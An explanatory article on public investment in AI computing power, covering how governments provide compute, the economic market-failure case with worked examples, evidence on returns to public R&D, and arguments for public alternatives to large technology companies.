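# Public investment in computing power for AI and research

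## What public compute is and how governments provide it

Public compute is computing power that governments pay for and make available to chosen users, most often university researchers, public bodies and small firms. A government may build a supercomputer and share out time on it, give researchers vouchers to spend with a commercial cloud company, or subsidise machines that private operators run. Scientists have used state-funded supercomputers for decades for work such as weather forecasting and climate modelling. Governments became newly interested when the leading artificial intelligence (AI) models began to require more computing power than a university or a young company could afford.

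This definition, which depends only on who pays, follows Davies and Vipra's *Computing Commons* (2025), a survey of such schemes for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that works on data and AI. The Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that supported the survey, sets a stricter standard for "public AI", whose results should be open to everyone and meet needs that commercial developers neglect. The think tank Common Wealth goes further and wants the public to own AI itself. Existing schemes only partly meet these standards.

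### Computing power and how to measure it

"Compute" means computing power, including the chips that do the arithmetic, the software that lets people use them, and the data centres that house them. Ordinary computers rely on a central processing unit (CPU), which handles most everyday tasks. A graphics processing unit (GPU) does many simple calculations at once. Chip makers designed GPUs to draw the images in video games, but between about 2010 and 2012 AI researchers began using them to train neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind most current AI. GPUs have been the field's standard hardware ever since.

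A GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour. Cloud companies charge by the GPU-hour, and public schemes often allocate computing time in the same unit. An index of actual rentals put the price of an H100, a widely used GPU from the American company Nvidia, at $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes in *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The same article gave the median advertised price as $3.53. A research group that ran 1,000 H100s around the clock for thirty days would use 720,000 GPU-hours, which would cost just under $2 million at the lower price.

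Chips differ in speed, so simply counting them is misleading. Analysts convert them into H100-equivalents instead. *AI Chip Sales*, by the research group Epoch AI, divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The speeds come from chip specifications, and Epoch AI calls the result an imperfect proxy for real performance.

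The world's AI chips totaled more than 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had access to about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, by the central estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The pilot of the National AI Research Resource, the US federal program for researchers, offered roughly 5,000 in August 2025, as Nagar and Eaves calculated in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (2025). The OpenAI and pilot estimates use different methods, but no plausible correction would close a gap of about 350 times.

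AI work uses compute at two stages, training and inference. In training, computers process a huge body of text or other data and adjust the model's parameters, which may number in the billions, until the model predicts that data well. The largest training runs need thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so the chips usually sit in one data centre with very fast links between them. Inference means running the finished model on an input, such as a question or an image, to compute an answer. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute that training took, but a popular service has to answer millions of people every day. Sastry, Heim and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), judged that inference already used most of the world's AI compute. On Epoch AI's reading of reported figures, about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to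 inference and the other half to research and training. Within research and training, experiments used more of the company's compute in 2024 than the final training runs did.

These differences affect what a public scheme should buy. A team that trains a large model from scratch needs many linked chips for weeks, while a health service that runs an existing model may need a few chips every day for years. Davies and Vipra's interviewees said most researchers and start-ups mainly want small clusters of GPUs for development work, along with software and technical help, although press coverage focuses on very large machines.

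### Compute as a lever of AI policy

Compute governance means using access to computing power to influence how people develop and use AI. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and hard to control, but AI chips are physical objects that a government can count and withhold, and a handful of companies dominate the key steps in making them. Sastry and colleagues identify three ways policymakers can use compute to govern AI: visibility, allocation and enforcement.

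Visibility means knowing who is building or using powerful AI. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report any training run above 10^26 operations to the government. Enforcement means acting against people who break the rules. Most enforcement ideas are still proposals, such as physically limiting how many chips an owner can link together or requiring several parties to consent before a risky training run can start.

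Public compute is a form of allocation, which means changing who gets compute in order to change what they build with it. Sastry and colleagues call state investment in AI supercomputers, and the distribution of time on them, perhaps the "paradigmatic examples" of allocation. A government can also allocate compute by denying it, as the United States did in October 2022 when it barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese organisations. In practice, allocation overlaps with monitoring and enforcement, since a government that lends out its own machines can learn something about what its users do and cut off those who misbehave.

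Governments can provide compute directly or give researchers money to buy it. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that many economists prefer cash to benefits in kind, but note that academic and non-profit projects often struggle to secure enough chips when they bid against much richer buyers for a limited supply. The strength of this argument for direct provision depends on how tight the supply is, and on whether a grant large enough to win the bidding would cost more than a public machine.

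### Four terms from economics

Much of the dispute over public compute involves four economic terms, which street lighting can illustrate. A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop people from using, such as the light from a street lamp. A spillover is the part of an activity's value that goes to people who don't pay for it. A householder who puts a lamp over her own gate, for example, also lights the pavement for passers-by. Market failure occurs when private buyers and sellers, acting in their own interest, provide less or more of something than would be best for society. If every household counts only its own benefit when deciding whether to put up a lamp, the street stays too dark. Government failure occurs when state action makes matters worse or costs more than it gains, as when a council puts up lamps five years late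 or only in the street where the councillors live.

Compute itself is not a public good, because a GPU working on one person's problem cannot work on another's at the same time, and its owner can exclude people from using it. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) similarly distinguishes frontier compute, which is highly rival, from knowledge, which people can copy without using it up. Users can produce public goods with compute, such as published findings or, in Nagar and Eaves's example, an encyclopaedia like Wikipedia. People who make such things capture little of their value in money, so Nagar and Eaves argue that they cannot afford the chips they increasingly need. The economic case for public compute therefore depends heavily on what its users do with it and whether they publish the results.

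### Five forms of provision

Davies and Vipra sort existing schemes into four families, based on documents, two expert roundtables and interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts. The oldest is the general-purpose government supercomputer, built for many kinds of science. The US Department of Energy runs several at its national laboratories, where users have worked on problems from weather forecasting to COVID-19. Their size saves on purchasing and energy, and a mix of chips lets one machine take on new kinds of work. But these projects are planned over five to ten years, so a poor choice of hardware is hard to undo. Britain's ARCHER2 supercomputer has only CPUs, which some critics now consider a mistake because CPUs are poorly suited to AI research.

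Public machines built for AI consist mainly of GPUs and come with software and staff suited to AI. One example is Isambard-AI in Bristol, part of the UK's AI Research Resource, which is housed in a modular data centre that its operators can upgrade piece by piece. The known weakness of these machines is that much of the money goes to companies that already dominate. Very few firms sell suitable chips, and several interviewees told Davies and Vipra that governments lose bargaining power when they buy hardware explicitly for AI. Large technology companies may also use a public machine to train their models and keep all the resulting value.

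Decentralised provision spreads public money over a network of smaller sites. Chinese cities have opened more than 30 such computing centres, by Nagar and Eaves's count, and since 2021 the national government has been trying to connect data centres across the country into one network. Nobody has yet shown that the approach works with very large investments. Different types of chip are hard to make work together, and distance between sites slows the constant exchange of results that large training runs require. Davies and Vipra also class India's Open Cloud Compute project as decentralised provision, but it is an awkward fit because they describe it as a non-governmental initiative that connects small private data centres.

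Under market-based provision, private companies own the machines and the government helps users pay for access. City vouchers in China cut computing costs for AI start-ups and researchers by 40 to 50 per cent, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024). India has chosen to subsidise approved users instead of following an earlier plan to build one cluster of 10,000 GPUs. A government can start such a scheme quickly because it needs no new institution, and it does not have to guess which chips researchers will want. However, the money goes to existing cloud companies. Sastry and colleagues warn that credits can strengthen the largest of them, the hyperscalers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google), and that this matters most for countries other than the United States and China, because their researchers then depend on foreign suppliers.

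A fifth form, advance purchase, has appeared since the survey. The government promises to buy a set amount of compute from a facility that does not yet exist. The builder can show banks and investors that promise as evidence of future income, and the government need not pay in full until the machines run. If a government commits to buying 50 million GPU-hours over five years at $2.74 each, the builder can count on $137 million in revenue. But if the market price then halves, the government is still committed to the old price, for chips that are by then several years old.

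Schemes often mix these forms. The US pilot, for instance, combines federal supercomputers with cloud credits donated by companies such as Microsoft. Terms of access also vary. Europe's shared supercomputers are free for research projects, but companies must agree to publish their results to get free access. Attaching such conditions is called conditionality.

### From weapons laboratories to AI factories

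Defence money paid for much of the early development of supercomputers in the United States. Davies and Vipra cite as examples the CDC 6600 of the 1960s and the later ILLIAC IV, which government laboratories used heavily. From the late twentieth century, governments set up permanent national centres, mainly for scientists and for state functions such as defence. The Department of Energy, which is responsible for the American nuclear arsenal and much civilian science, put its largest machines at laboratories such as Oak Ridge and Argonne, where they simulated both nuclear weapons and the climate. In Britain, the research councils, the public bodies that fund university science, paid for a series of national machines, most recently the ARCHER line at the University of Edinburgh. Japan spent nearly $1 billion on its Fugaku supercomputer.

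European countries kept their own centres but began to pool some capacity. The Partnership for Advanced Computing in Europe, set up in 2010, let scientists use machines in other member countries. The European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, followed in 2018. Under it, the EU and the participating states buy supercomputers together, with the EU covering half the cost and the states the other half. The EU's share of machine time goes to researchers across the Union, and each state decides who may use its own share.

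These programmes suited physicists and climate scientists. They concentrated capacity in a few large centres, admitted mostly academics and government agencies, and bought CPU-based machines in cycles that often lasted more than five years. AI developers wanted GPUs at short notice. The mismatch became clearer as models grew. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had about 1.5 billion parameters, while GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion and cost millions of dollars to train.

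After 2020, governments began to design compute schemes specifically for AI. The United States and Britain set up AI research resources. In 2024 the EU amended EuroHPC's founding rules to create "AI Factories", which combine AI supercomputers with support for start-ups and industry, and it has since planned much larger "gigafactories". EuroHPC's budget for 2021 to 2027 is about €7 billion, and the AI Factories programme includes nine new supercomputers, according to Nagar and Eaves.

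Other centres adapted their existing scientific supercomputers. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre worked with two universities and its hardware suppliers to turn its Alps supercomputer into a platform for training AI models. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how engineers had to clear storage bottlenecks and stabilise the links between chips before a large training run could succeed. The project produced Apertus, a pair of language models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, which the partners released in September 2025 with the training data and code. An updated version, described by Xu, Turki and colleagues in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), also handles images and sound. Its developers present it as proof that public institutions can build such models openly, but acknowledge that fully open models still perform less well than those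 released with only their weights, the numbers that training produces.

Supporters of public compute make four main arguments. Economists who cite market failure argue that private buyers spend too little on research that benefits everyone, so the state should supply the compute it needs. Critics of the large technology companies want a public alternative, so that a few firms do not decide what gets built and who may use it. Ministers in many countries want computing power under national control, for security and to help domestic industry grow. Others argue that governments can use public compute to direct AI towards work of lasting benefit, including safety research that companies may neglect. Opponents reply that private investors already build compute on a vast scale, and that governments tend to buy late, choose the wrong machines and enrich the companies they hoped to counterbalance.

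## The market-failure argument for public compute

The economic case for public compute applies an older argument for public research. The economists Richard Nelson, in "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959), and Kenneth Arrow, in "Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention" (1962), argued that companies competing for profit would do less research than society should want, especially basic research whose uses nobody can foresee.

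### Why firms underinvest in knowledge

Arrow treated research as the production of information, which is hard to sell. Buyers cannot judge what a piece of information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay. Anyone who buys it can pass it on at almost no cost. Patents solve only part of this problem because no patent office could trace everyone who benefits from a discovery. In Arrow's example, a researcher shows after long tests that a certain metal withstands high heat. The tests benefit every manufacturer who chooses the metal for that reason. They also benefit a second researcher who is encouraged by the result to try chemically related metals, and that researcher's customers.

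Charging for information also wastes some of its potential value. Information costs next to nothing to share once it exists, so the best price for society is close to zero, but at that price nobody has a commercial reason to produce it. A firm that charges a high price for its discovery or keeps it secret may recover its costs, but fewer people will use it.

Research is also risky, and researchers cannot insure themselves against failure. Insurance that paid out whenever a project failed would leave them little reason to succeed, much as an oversized fire policy tempts an owner to burn the building down. A large company can run many projects and let the successes pay for the failures, but Arrow considered this only a partial solution.

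These problems are worst in basic research, because its findings serve mainly as raw material for other research. Nelson's example was Louis Pasteur's work on chicken cholera. Pasteur accidentally gave some chickens a weakened strain. When a fresh culture later did not kill them, he set out to find out why. Nelson thought firms with a wide range of products had the best reason to pay for such work, since a surprising result is more likely to be useful for one of their products.

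Arrow showed algebraically that even a perfect patent would give the inventor of something important too small a reward. Some made-up prices illustrate this. If a new process cuts the cost of an article from $10 to $9, the inventor can charge manufacturers a royalty of $1. The price stays at $10 and the inventor collects the whole gain. If the process cuts the cost to $2, the inventor may earn most from a royalty of $5, because a lower price attracts many more buyers. The price then falls to $7, and the inventor cannot collect the $3 that customers save on each article.

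### When a subsidy pays

A project costs *c*, creates value *p* that its funder can capture, and has spillovers worth *s* to everyone else. A private funder pays if *p* covers *c*, while society gains if *p* + *s* covers *c*. The market fails on projects where *p* is less than *c* but *p* + *s* is more.

A research group might need 100,000 GPU-hours to build a tool that it will publish openly. At $2.35 an hour, a little below the rental price in October 2026, the computing costs $235,000. The tool is worth $1 million to society, but a firm that funded it could capture only $100,000 of that value, and other people would gain the remaining $900,000. No firm will pay for the project, because the firm would lose $135,000. A subsidy of $135,000 would cover that loss.

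A large spillover is not enough to justify a subsidy, as a comparison of three projects with the same $235,000 cost shows.

| Project | Value to funder (*p*) | Value to others (*s*) | Without a subsidy | Case for a subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that the group publishes | $100,000 | $900,000 | Nobody pays | Yes, $135,000 |
| Commercial product | $300,000 | $900,000 | The funder pays | None, since it goes ahead anyway |
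| Tool that the group keeps secret | $100,000 | $50,000 | Nobody pays | None, since it costs more than it is worth |

A government that supports a commercial product merely replaces private money with its own. Conditions on subsidies matter because the same computation can be worth subsidizing if the group publishes the result, but not if it keeps the result secret.

Estimates of how much value innovators keep vary widely. The economists Myers and Lanahan studied small American firms that won energy research grants. Some states topped up the federal grants automatically, so they could compare firms whose funding differed for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work. They matched the text of the funding calls to later patents and found that each patent by a grant winner led to about three more by other inventors. The winners captured between 25 and 50 per cent of the value, according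 to Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026). The economist William Nordhaus estimated that firms recover far less, perhaps 2 per cent of the value of their new technologies, according to the online essay *R&D is a huge externality so why do markets do so much*. The funder in the example above captures 10 per cent, which is well within this range.

Officials cannot observe *p* or *s* for a project that has not started, and applicants who want a subsidy have reason to understate what they could earn. Arrow doubted that there was a better method than estimating future returns from past ones. His discussion of insurance suggests that a scheme should cover only part of the computing cost, so that users have a reason to economise. Medical insurers often make patients pay part of the bill for the same reason.

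### Total supply and who gets it

Advocates of public compute often treat two claims as one: that markets build too little compute in total, and that markets allocate too little of it to work whose results nobody can sell. Nelson's and Arrow's reasoning supports only the second. It depends on information being hard to sell, whereas data-centre owners can easily sell GPU-hours because they can turn away anyone who does not pay. It does not imply that these owners will build too little compute, and private companies had already installed most of the world's 15 million or more H100-equivalents by the start of 2026.

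Funding more public-interest research would add a little to total demand for computing power, and owners would in time build a little more to meet it. Even a hundred times the roughly 5,000 H100-equivalents offered by the US pilot would have been only about 3 per cent of the world's stock. While chips are scarce, a subsidy mostly moves them from one user to another, which can still be worthwhile if the new user's work has larger spillovers.

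Arrow also mentioned highways and bridges, which governments build because they are hard to provide in small pieces. Once a bridge is open, one more crossing costs almost nothing, so a toll high enough to pay for the bridge turns away people who should cross. A supercomputer is comparable only while it would otherwise stand idle, because each new job on a busy machine delays someone else's.

### Compute as an input to public goods

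Nagar and Eaves make the allocation argument for AI. They argue that governments already pay for university research because its results earn little money, so governments should also pay for the compute this research now needs. They accept that early-stage American start-ups may be able to find private finance. They also ask whether schemes that serve industry as well as researchers, such as Europe's AI Factories, should be limited to those who create public goods. Under the *p* + *s* rule, a firm should qualify only if its work spills over to others and would not go ahead without help.

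Some examples of AI in science complicate the market-failure argument. Google DeepMind built AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and Microsoft built MatterGen, which proposes new materials. Both companies released their code, so private firms sometimes pay for public goods. The case for public money therefore depends on the projects that firms don't fund.

Dean Ball made a more market-friendly case in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, in early 2024. Ball, who counts himself among the "techno-optimists and classical liberals", thought policymakers were too eager to regulate AI and wanted the government to build useful things instead, including research computing. His main reason was that leading AI companies were publishing less as competition grew. He defended their right to keep secrets, but thought such an important technology needed public research that could keep pace.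 In terms of the rule, secrecy reduces the spillover from private research, which makes open research more valuable.

Ball approved of the US pilot's use of subsidised cloud access, but wanted a publicly owned cloud in the long run because he expected renting to cost more. The official task force had put the cost of the full programme at $2.6 billion over six years. Spent entirely on rentals at the October 2026 price, that would keep about 18,000 H100s running around the clock. Ball also wanted the federal government to run the scheme instead of California, where legislators had proposed a public cluster called CalCompute. He argued that a state would favour its own researchers and that state schemes would bid against one another for scarce chips.

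### What research spending returns to society

The market-failure argument would have little practical force if public research spending returned little. Jones and Summers (2020) used the growth of the whole American economy to estimate the return on research and development (R&D). Income per person has grown by about 1.8 per cent a year, and the country spends about 2.7 per cent of its income on R&D. If R&D causes all the growth, one year's spending raises income permanently by 1.8 per cent. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, that gain is worth 1.8 ÷ 5, or 36 per cent of one year's income. Dividing 36 by 2.7 gives a benefit of about $13.30 for every dollar spent.

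The same figures imply a yearly return of 67 per cent. Jones and Summers still found benefits several times the cost under more cautious assumptions, such as delays before new ideas spread and the cost of the equipment needed to use them. With better health and gains abroad included, the benefit can exceed $20 for each dollar spent. But the method assumes that innovation drives growth, and it averages private and public spending together.

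Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025), in *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, studied government spending separately by tracking what happened after Congress changed the research budgets of five agencies, including NASA and the National Institutes of Health. Budgets may rise because the economy is weak or a technology looks promising, and either could affect later growth, so they used the legislative record to identify changes that had other causes. Matt Clancy, in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, counts 218 large changes in the record and notes that the results barely change when the analysis includes all of them.

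Fieldhouse and Mertens's *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023, revised 2025) treats past research as a stock of capital that loses value with age. When civilian budget increases raised the government's stock by 1 per cent, business productivity eventually rose by about 0.2 per cent, mostly after eight to fifteen years. Some of that gain came from roads and schools that states built in the same period. Excluding infrastructure, the direct effect was about 0.11 per cent. The stock averaged 6.6 per cent of national income, so a 1 per cent increase costs about 0.066 per cent of income and adds roughly 0.11 per cent to output every year, a yearly return of about 167 per cent. The paper's own estimates run from 140 to 210 per cent, whereas its 2023 abstract gave 150 to 300 per cent.

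Fieldhouse and Mertens checked their figures against other work. If all R&D returns 67 per cent and private R&D returns 55 per cent, as another group of economists estimated, then government R&D must return about 81 per cent. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it gives a much lower figure than their own. Clancy notes that their study also has few observations, because it covers one country over about 70 years. Arnaud Dyèvre instead used patents to match government research to the firms likely to benefit, which gave him a little over 7,000 data points. He found that a 1 per cent increase in relevant government R&D raised a firm's productivity by about 0.024 per cent after five years. Clancy considers that consistent with Jones and Summers.

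These estimates are much stronger evidence for funding public research than for buying public computers. Official statistics record most spending on major research facilities and equipment as equipment or buildings, so it falls outside the R&D capital that Fieldhouse and Mertens measured. They found considerably lower returns on public infrastructure. Their figures are also averages over many fields since the Second World War, and do not directly measure the effect of an extra GPU-hour. A government that bought a supercomputer without funding the people to use it could not expect a return of 140 per cent.

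Their results for defence research loosely fit Arrow's account. They found no reliable effect of defence R&D on productivity within fifteen years. One would expect small spillovers, because much of this work is secret and most of the money goes on developing weapons instead of basic research. But the estimates were too imprecise to rule spillovers out.

A country gains less from its public research than the world as a whole does. In *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth*, De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues (2026) tracked productivity in 69 foreign economies and estimated that the United States captures about half of the benefits of its civilian public research. In the worked example, if half the $900,000 spillover went abroad, the country would still gain $550,000 in total from a project that cost $235,000. A smaller country or a single American state would probably keep a smaller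 share, which gives each a reason to wait for others to pay.

Public spending could still add nothing if it displaced private research. Fieldhouse and Mertens found the opposite, although private R&D rose only slightly after civilian budget increases. Terence Kealey, a biomedical scientist, opposes government funding of science. *A Science Funding Contrarian*, a review of his work in Issues in Science and Technology, replies that drug companies rely heavily on publicly funded knowledge even though they pay for nearly all drug development themselves. Innovation Growth Lab finds "little consensus" on the size of the return. The Federation of American Scientists' *Research Agenda* adds that the field cannot yet answer basic questions about what research spending produces compared with the alternatives. For public compute, one important alternative is to give researchers the money.

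### Grants or machines

A critic can accept all of this and still oppose state-owned computers. The critic could argue that because the market fails to pay for knowledge, the government should fund it through grants to good researchers, who could rent GPUs, or hire a statistician or buy laboratory equipment if that would help more. Arrow leaned this way in his closing remarks, suggesting that governments could contract with individuals as well as firms if researchers could rent the equipment they needed.

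Compute is also only one of the costs of research. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, expect AI to make new hypotheses almost free, leaving testing as the main constraint. Some fields can do much of their testing on a computer, but in medicine a promising molecule must still go through trials that may take a decade, and one estimate puts the cost of a new drug at $2.6 billion. Free GPU-hours would do little for a team that cannot afford the trials.

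Supporters of public machines reply that nobody can buy a large computer in small pieces, so a hundred grants of $50,000 will not pay for a cluster that can train a big model. But researchers can rent machines by the hour, and most want only small clusters. The reply holds for the few projects that need thousands of closely linked chips at once, if no cloud company will rent them that many for a few weeks.

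Bulk discounts are a better reason for the state to buy computing power than to own the hardware. One large order should get a lower price than many small ones, although governments have less bargaining power when very few companies sell suitable chips. A research council could negotiate a bulk discount with a cloud company and let grant holders use it, without the government owning any hardware.

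Long private contracts may also shut out small users. If AI companies reserve most of a data centre for years, a university with a two-year grant must compete for what is left, however valuable its project. Nagar and Eaves argue that universities cannot contract for large numbers of GPUs because they lack the budgets, but a larger grant would solve that problem. Long contracts are a separate barrier only where capacity is so tight that money alone will not secure it in time. In that case, the government could reserve capacity for researchers for several years, but it would still be taking those chips from other buyers and would bear the loss if prices fell.

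Allocation by merit is the weakest of the four replies. A panel can give time on a public machine to the best proposals instead of the richest applicants, but grant panels do the same with money. Public allocation also doesn't guarantee good choices. Arrow cited the economist Charles Hitch's view that governments tend to avoid risky projects and to centralise too much, and a national machine with a single panel could have both faults.

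The replies that hold therefore justify the government buying computing time more often than owning the machines. Ownership requires a further reason, such as a lower cost per hour that researchers actually use. Ball expects that a public cloud would eventually be cheaper than renting, but that depends on how well the government runs it.

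## The argument for a public alternative to the large technology companies

Vouchers would satisfy most economists who worry about market failure, but not critics of the large technology companies, who argue that whoever owns computing power gains power over the people who depend on it. Vouchers would fund purchases from these companies without reducing that power, so the critics want the public to run, or at least control, part of the supply.

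### How compute becomes private power

The law professor Ganesh Sitaraman has developed the argument with several co-authors at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group at Vanderbilt University. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal describe AI as a supply chain with four layers: hardware, cloud infrastructure, data and models, and applications. Monopolies or near-monopolies supply the chips and the equipment that makes them. Only a few companies can afford to build the largest cloud data centres with those chips. Anyone who trains a model or sells an application depends on both the suppliers and the cloud companies.

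Firms in that position can charge high prices and choose their customers. Big cloud providers often prefer long contracts with the largest AI laboratories, according to Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*, a Romanian report based on Politico's journalism. Model developers can set terms too. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) point out in a conference paper, *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public*, that OpenAI forbids customers to use its models' output to develop competing models.

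Some customers get a lower price in exchange for their data. Software developers who use a company's AI coding assistant through its cheap subscription usually have to work inside the company's own program, which records their prompts, corrections and error messages. These records are valuable for training the next model. Tan and colleagues report that developers who use the same model through independent software pay several times as much.

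Free and open models offer some protection, but their owners can change the terms of access. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, ended free access to its Qwen Code tool in April 2026. Running an open model also takes computing power. Tan and colleagues compare this to a library where the books are free but so numerous that readers must hire a private guide to find one. In practice, only people who can pay the guide get to read the books.

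### What counts as public AI

Advocates disagree about how public a scheme must be. Sitaraman and Pascal set a demanding test, under which the government would pay for, own and run parts of the supply chain alongside private ones. They also want it to regulate private AI companies much as it regulates electricity suppliers, to keep them competing and stop them abusing their power. Their plan depends on government engineers, who could build systems and would be better at judging what private firms offer. Sitaraman and Pascal blame reliance on contractors for failures such as the botched launch of the website for the Affordable Care Act, the American health-insurance reform.

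*The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025), which compares schemes under nine governments, uses a looser definition. It counts any government effort to develop AI infrastructure, including contracts with private firms, but excludes regulation. Privately made tools can also meet Mozilla's standard of openness and public need.

Joshua Tan works at the Public AI Network, which campaigns for public AI. His paper with Vincent and others sets out four principles. Public money should pay for running and adapting models as well as training them. People outside the big companies should be able to build with competitive models. The institutions that host the models should answer to the public, as universities, national laboratories and some non-profits do. Private firms should make commitments on openness, safety and community control.

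Whether the US pilot counts as public AI depends on the definition. Sitaraman and Parek include it as public AI, under what they call outsourced provision. Sitaraman and Pascal consider it "not truly public" because it relies on private companies. New York's Empire AI is closer to their ideal, although the state government does not run it directly. The state provides money, and scientists at partner universities make the technical decisions about a shared computing centre in Buffalo.

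### How a public provider would restrain private ones

A public provider could hold down private sellers' prices without taking many of their customers. Suppose a university laboratory would pay up to $6 for a GPU-hour, and only one company can supply the chips it needs. The company can charge almost $6. Then a public centre opens and charges $2.50, but the laboratory would have to apply and wait its turn, which it considers as bad as paying another $1 an hour. The company must now cut its price to $3.50 to keep the laboratory's business. The laboratory saves about $250,000 on 100,000 GPU-hours, and it may never use the public centre.

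A public computing centre gives a laboratory what economists call an outside option, the best deal it could get elsewhere. This limits both the price a company can charge and the other terms it can demand. For example, a company that insists on reusing a customer's data risks losing that customer to a public centre that does not.

A laboratory's threat to move to a public computing centre works only if it could leave. If the centre has room for ten laboratories and a thousand want to move, the company can lose ten and keep charging the others $6. The laboratory must also be eligible to use the public machines, and its programs must run on them without months of rewriting.

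The benefit of a public option also depends on how much market power private suppliers have. The rental market for ordinary GPUs already looks fairly competitive. In October 2026, actual rentals cost about a fifth less than the median advertised price, which suggests that many buyers can bargain. The argument for a public option is stronger for users who need thousands of linked chips at once, because fewer companies can supply them.

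Public providers can also impose terms that commercial sellers will not, such as requiring users to publish their results. A cloud company with that rule would lose every customer who wanted secrecy, but a public centre could do without them. Tan and colleagues suggest that governments could also make access for independent auditors a condition of funding. The host would keep a dated copy of each version of a model so that auditors would know which one they were testing. At present, researchers who test a commercial model often cannot confirm that it is the version the public uses.

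Lower prices and open research are conflicting goals for a public computing centre, though advocates of public AI often promise both from one machine. The more a centre demands of its users, the fewer customers of commercial providers can credibly threaten to switch to it. A start-up that needs to keep its work secret, for example, gains no bargaining power from free computing time if it must publish that work. A centre meant to hold down prices should therefore accept almost anyone on ordinary terms, while one meant to produce open research has to turn many businesses away.

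### Open models trained on public machines

Researchers have already used public supercomputers to train openly available AI models. BigScience, a research collaboration led by the AI company Hugging Face, trained BLOOM on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, and released it in 2022. It has 176 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-3. BigScience valued its grant of computing time from French research bodies at about €3 million. Anyone can download BLOOM, but its licence bars certain uses, so it does not meet the usual definition of open source.

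Switzerland's Apertus is less than half that size but more open, since its training data and code are public too. The Swiss supercomputer does not run the model for the public, which is a separate expense. Its main host is the Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit that pools computing power from donors in several countries, so much of the public's access to this state-trained model depends on donations.

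Full openness is hard to achieve, even for projects that aim for it. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, a UN-backed body that certifies open software and data serving development goals, had not certified any AI systems by mid-2026, according to the UN University report *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Certifiers are still working out how to adapt a standard written for software to AI, which also depends on training data and model weights.

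In Europe, research groups used public computing grants to train separate models for languages such as Finnish, Italian, Norwegian and Swedish. These models served speakers whom the leading commercial developers had neglected, but Tan and colleagues concede that the approach divided a limited supply of compute among separate projects, and no single project had enough to build a leading model.

OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European institutions, is trying to correct this. It has more than 10 million GPU-hours on four European supercomputers. Renting H100s for that many hours would cost about $27 million at October 2026 prices, though the comparison is rough because the four machines use different chips. OpenAI's estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents could provide the same number of GPU-hours in about six hours. Tan and colleagues call the quality of Europe's public models so far "unremarkable"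 compared with private open models such as DeepSeek's.

The best evidence that people will choose a publicly supported model comes from LAION, a German non-profit. It used public supercomputers in Germany and Italy to train openCLIP, which matches pictures with text, and CLAP, which matches sounds with text. In January 2026, Tan and colleagues collected monthly download counts from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

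| Model | Developer | Downloads a month |
|---|---|---|
| CLAP | LAION, on public machines | 14 million |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 6 million |
| openCLIP, each main version | LAION, on public machines | 1 to 2 million |
| Pythia | EleutherAI, a non-profit | 900,000 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit | 170,000 |

Downloads are a crude measure of use. One automated system may fetch the same file thousands of times, while a company can download a model once and serve millions of people with it. Jenia Jitsev, one of the paper's co-authors, also works at LAION and at the German centre that supplied some of its computing power. The download counts are still informative. LAION succeeded with fairly small, specialised models that a public machine could train well. Among the general language models in the table, Meta's had nearly seven times as many downloads as Pythia and 35 times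 as many as OLMo. The paper includes no download counts for BLOOM or Apertus.

Other public schemes offer access to existing models instead of training new ones. In the United States, the National Deep Inference Fabric runs open models on shared machines so that researchers can examine and alter the models' internal workings remotely. This costs far less than training a new model, but it depends on companies continuing to release their models.

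### Who gets the money

The main objection to a public alternative is that it pays the companies whose power it was meant to limit. A public data centre competes with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which sell computing time, but not with Nvidia, which sells chips to all of them. A government that buys Nvidia chips while they are scarce adds to the demand that keeps their price high.

Davies and Vipra's interviewees warned that governments have particularly little bargaining power when they buy machines only for AI. A laboratory that wants a computer for many sciences can threaten to buy fewer GPUs and more CPUs, but a minister who has promised an AI cluster by next year cannot. The few possible suppliers can also learn the minister's budget and deadline from the public announcement.

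The choice of chip also affects later purchases, because researchers write programs for the machines they have. NVIDIA (2026) reports that it is building the US Department of Energy's largest supercomputer for scientific research, at Argonne National Laboratory, and supporting seven more systems at Argonne and Los Alamos. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA's $1 Billion Plan Aims To Supercharge America's AI Science Race*, argues that placing Nvidia's technology in laboratories and universities ensures that the next generation of scientists will work mainly with the company's chips and software. The next public buyer then has a good practical reason to choose Nvidia again.

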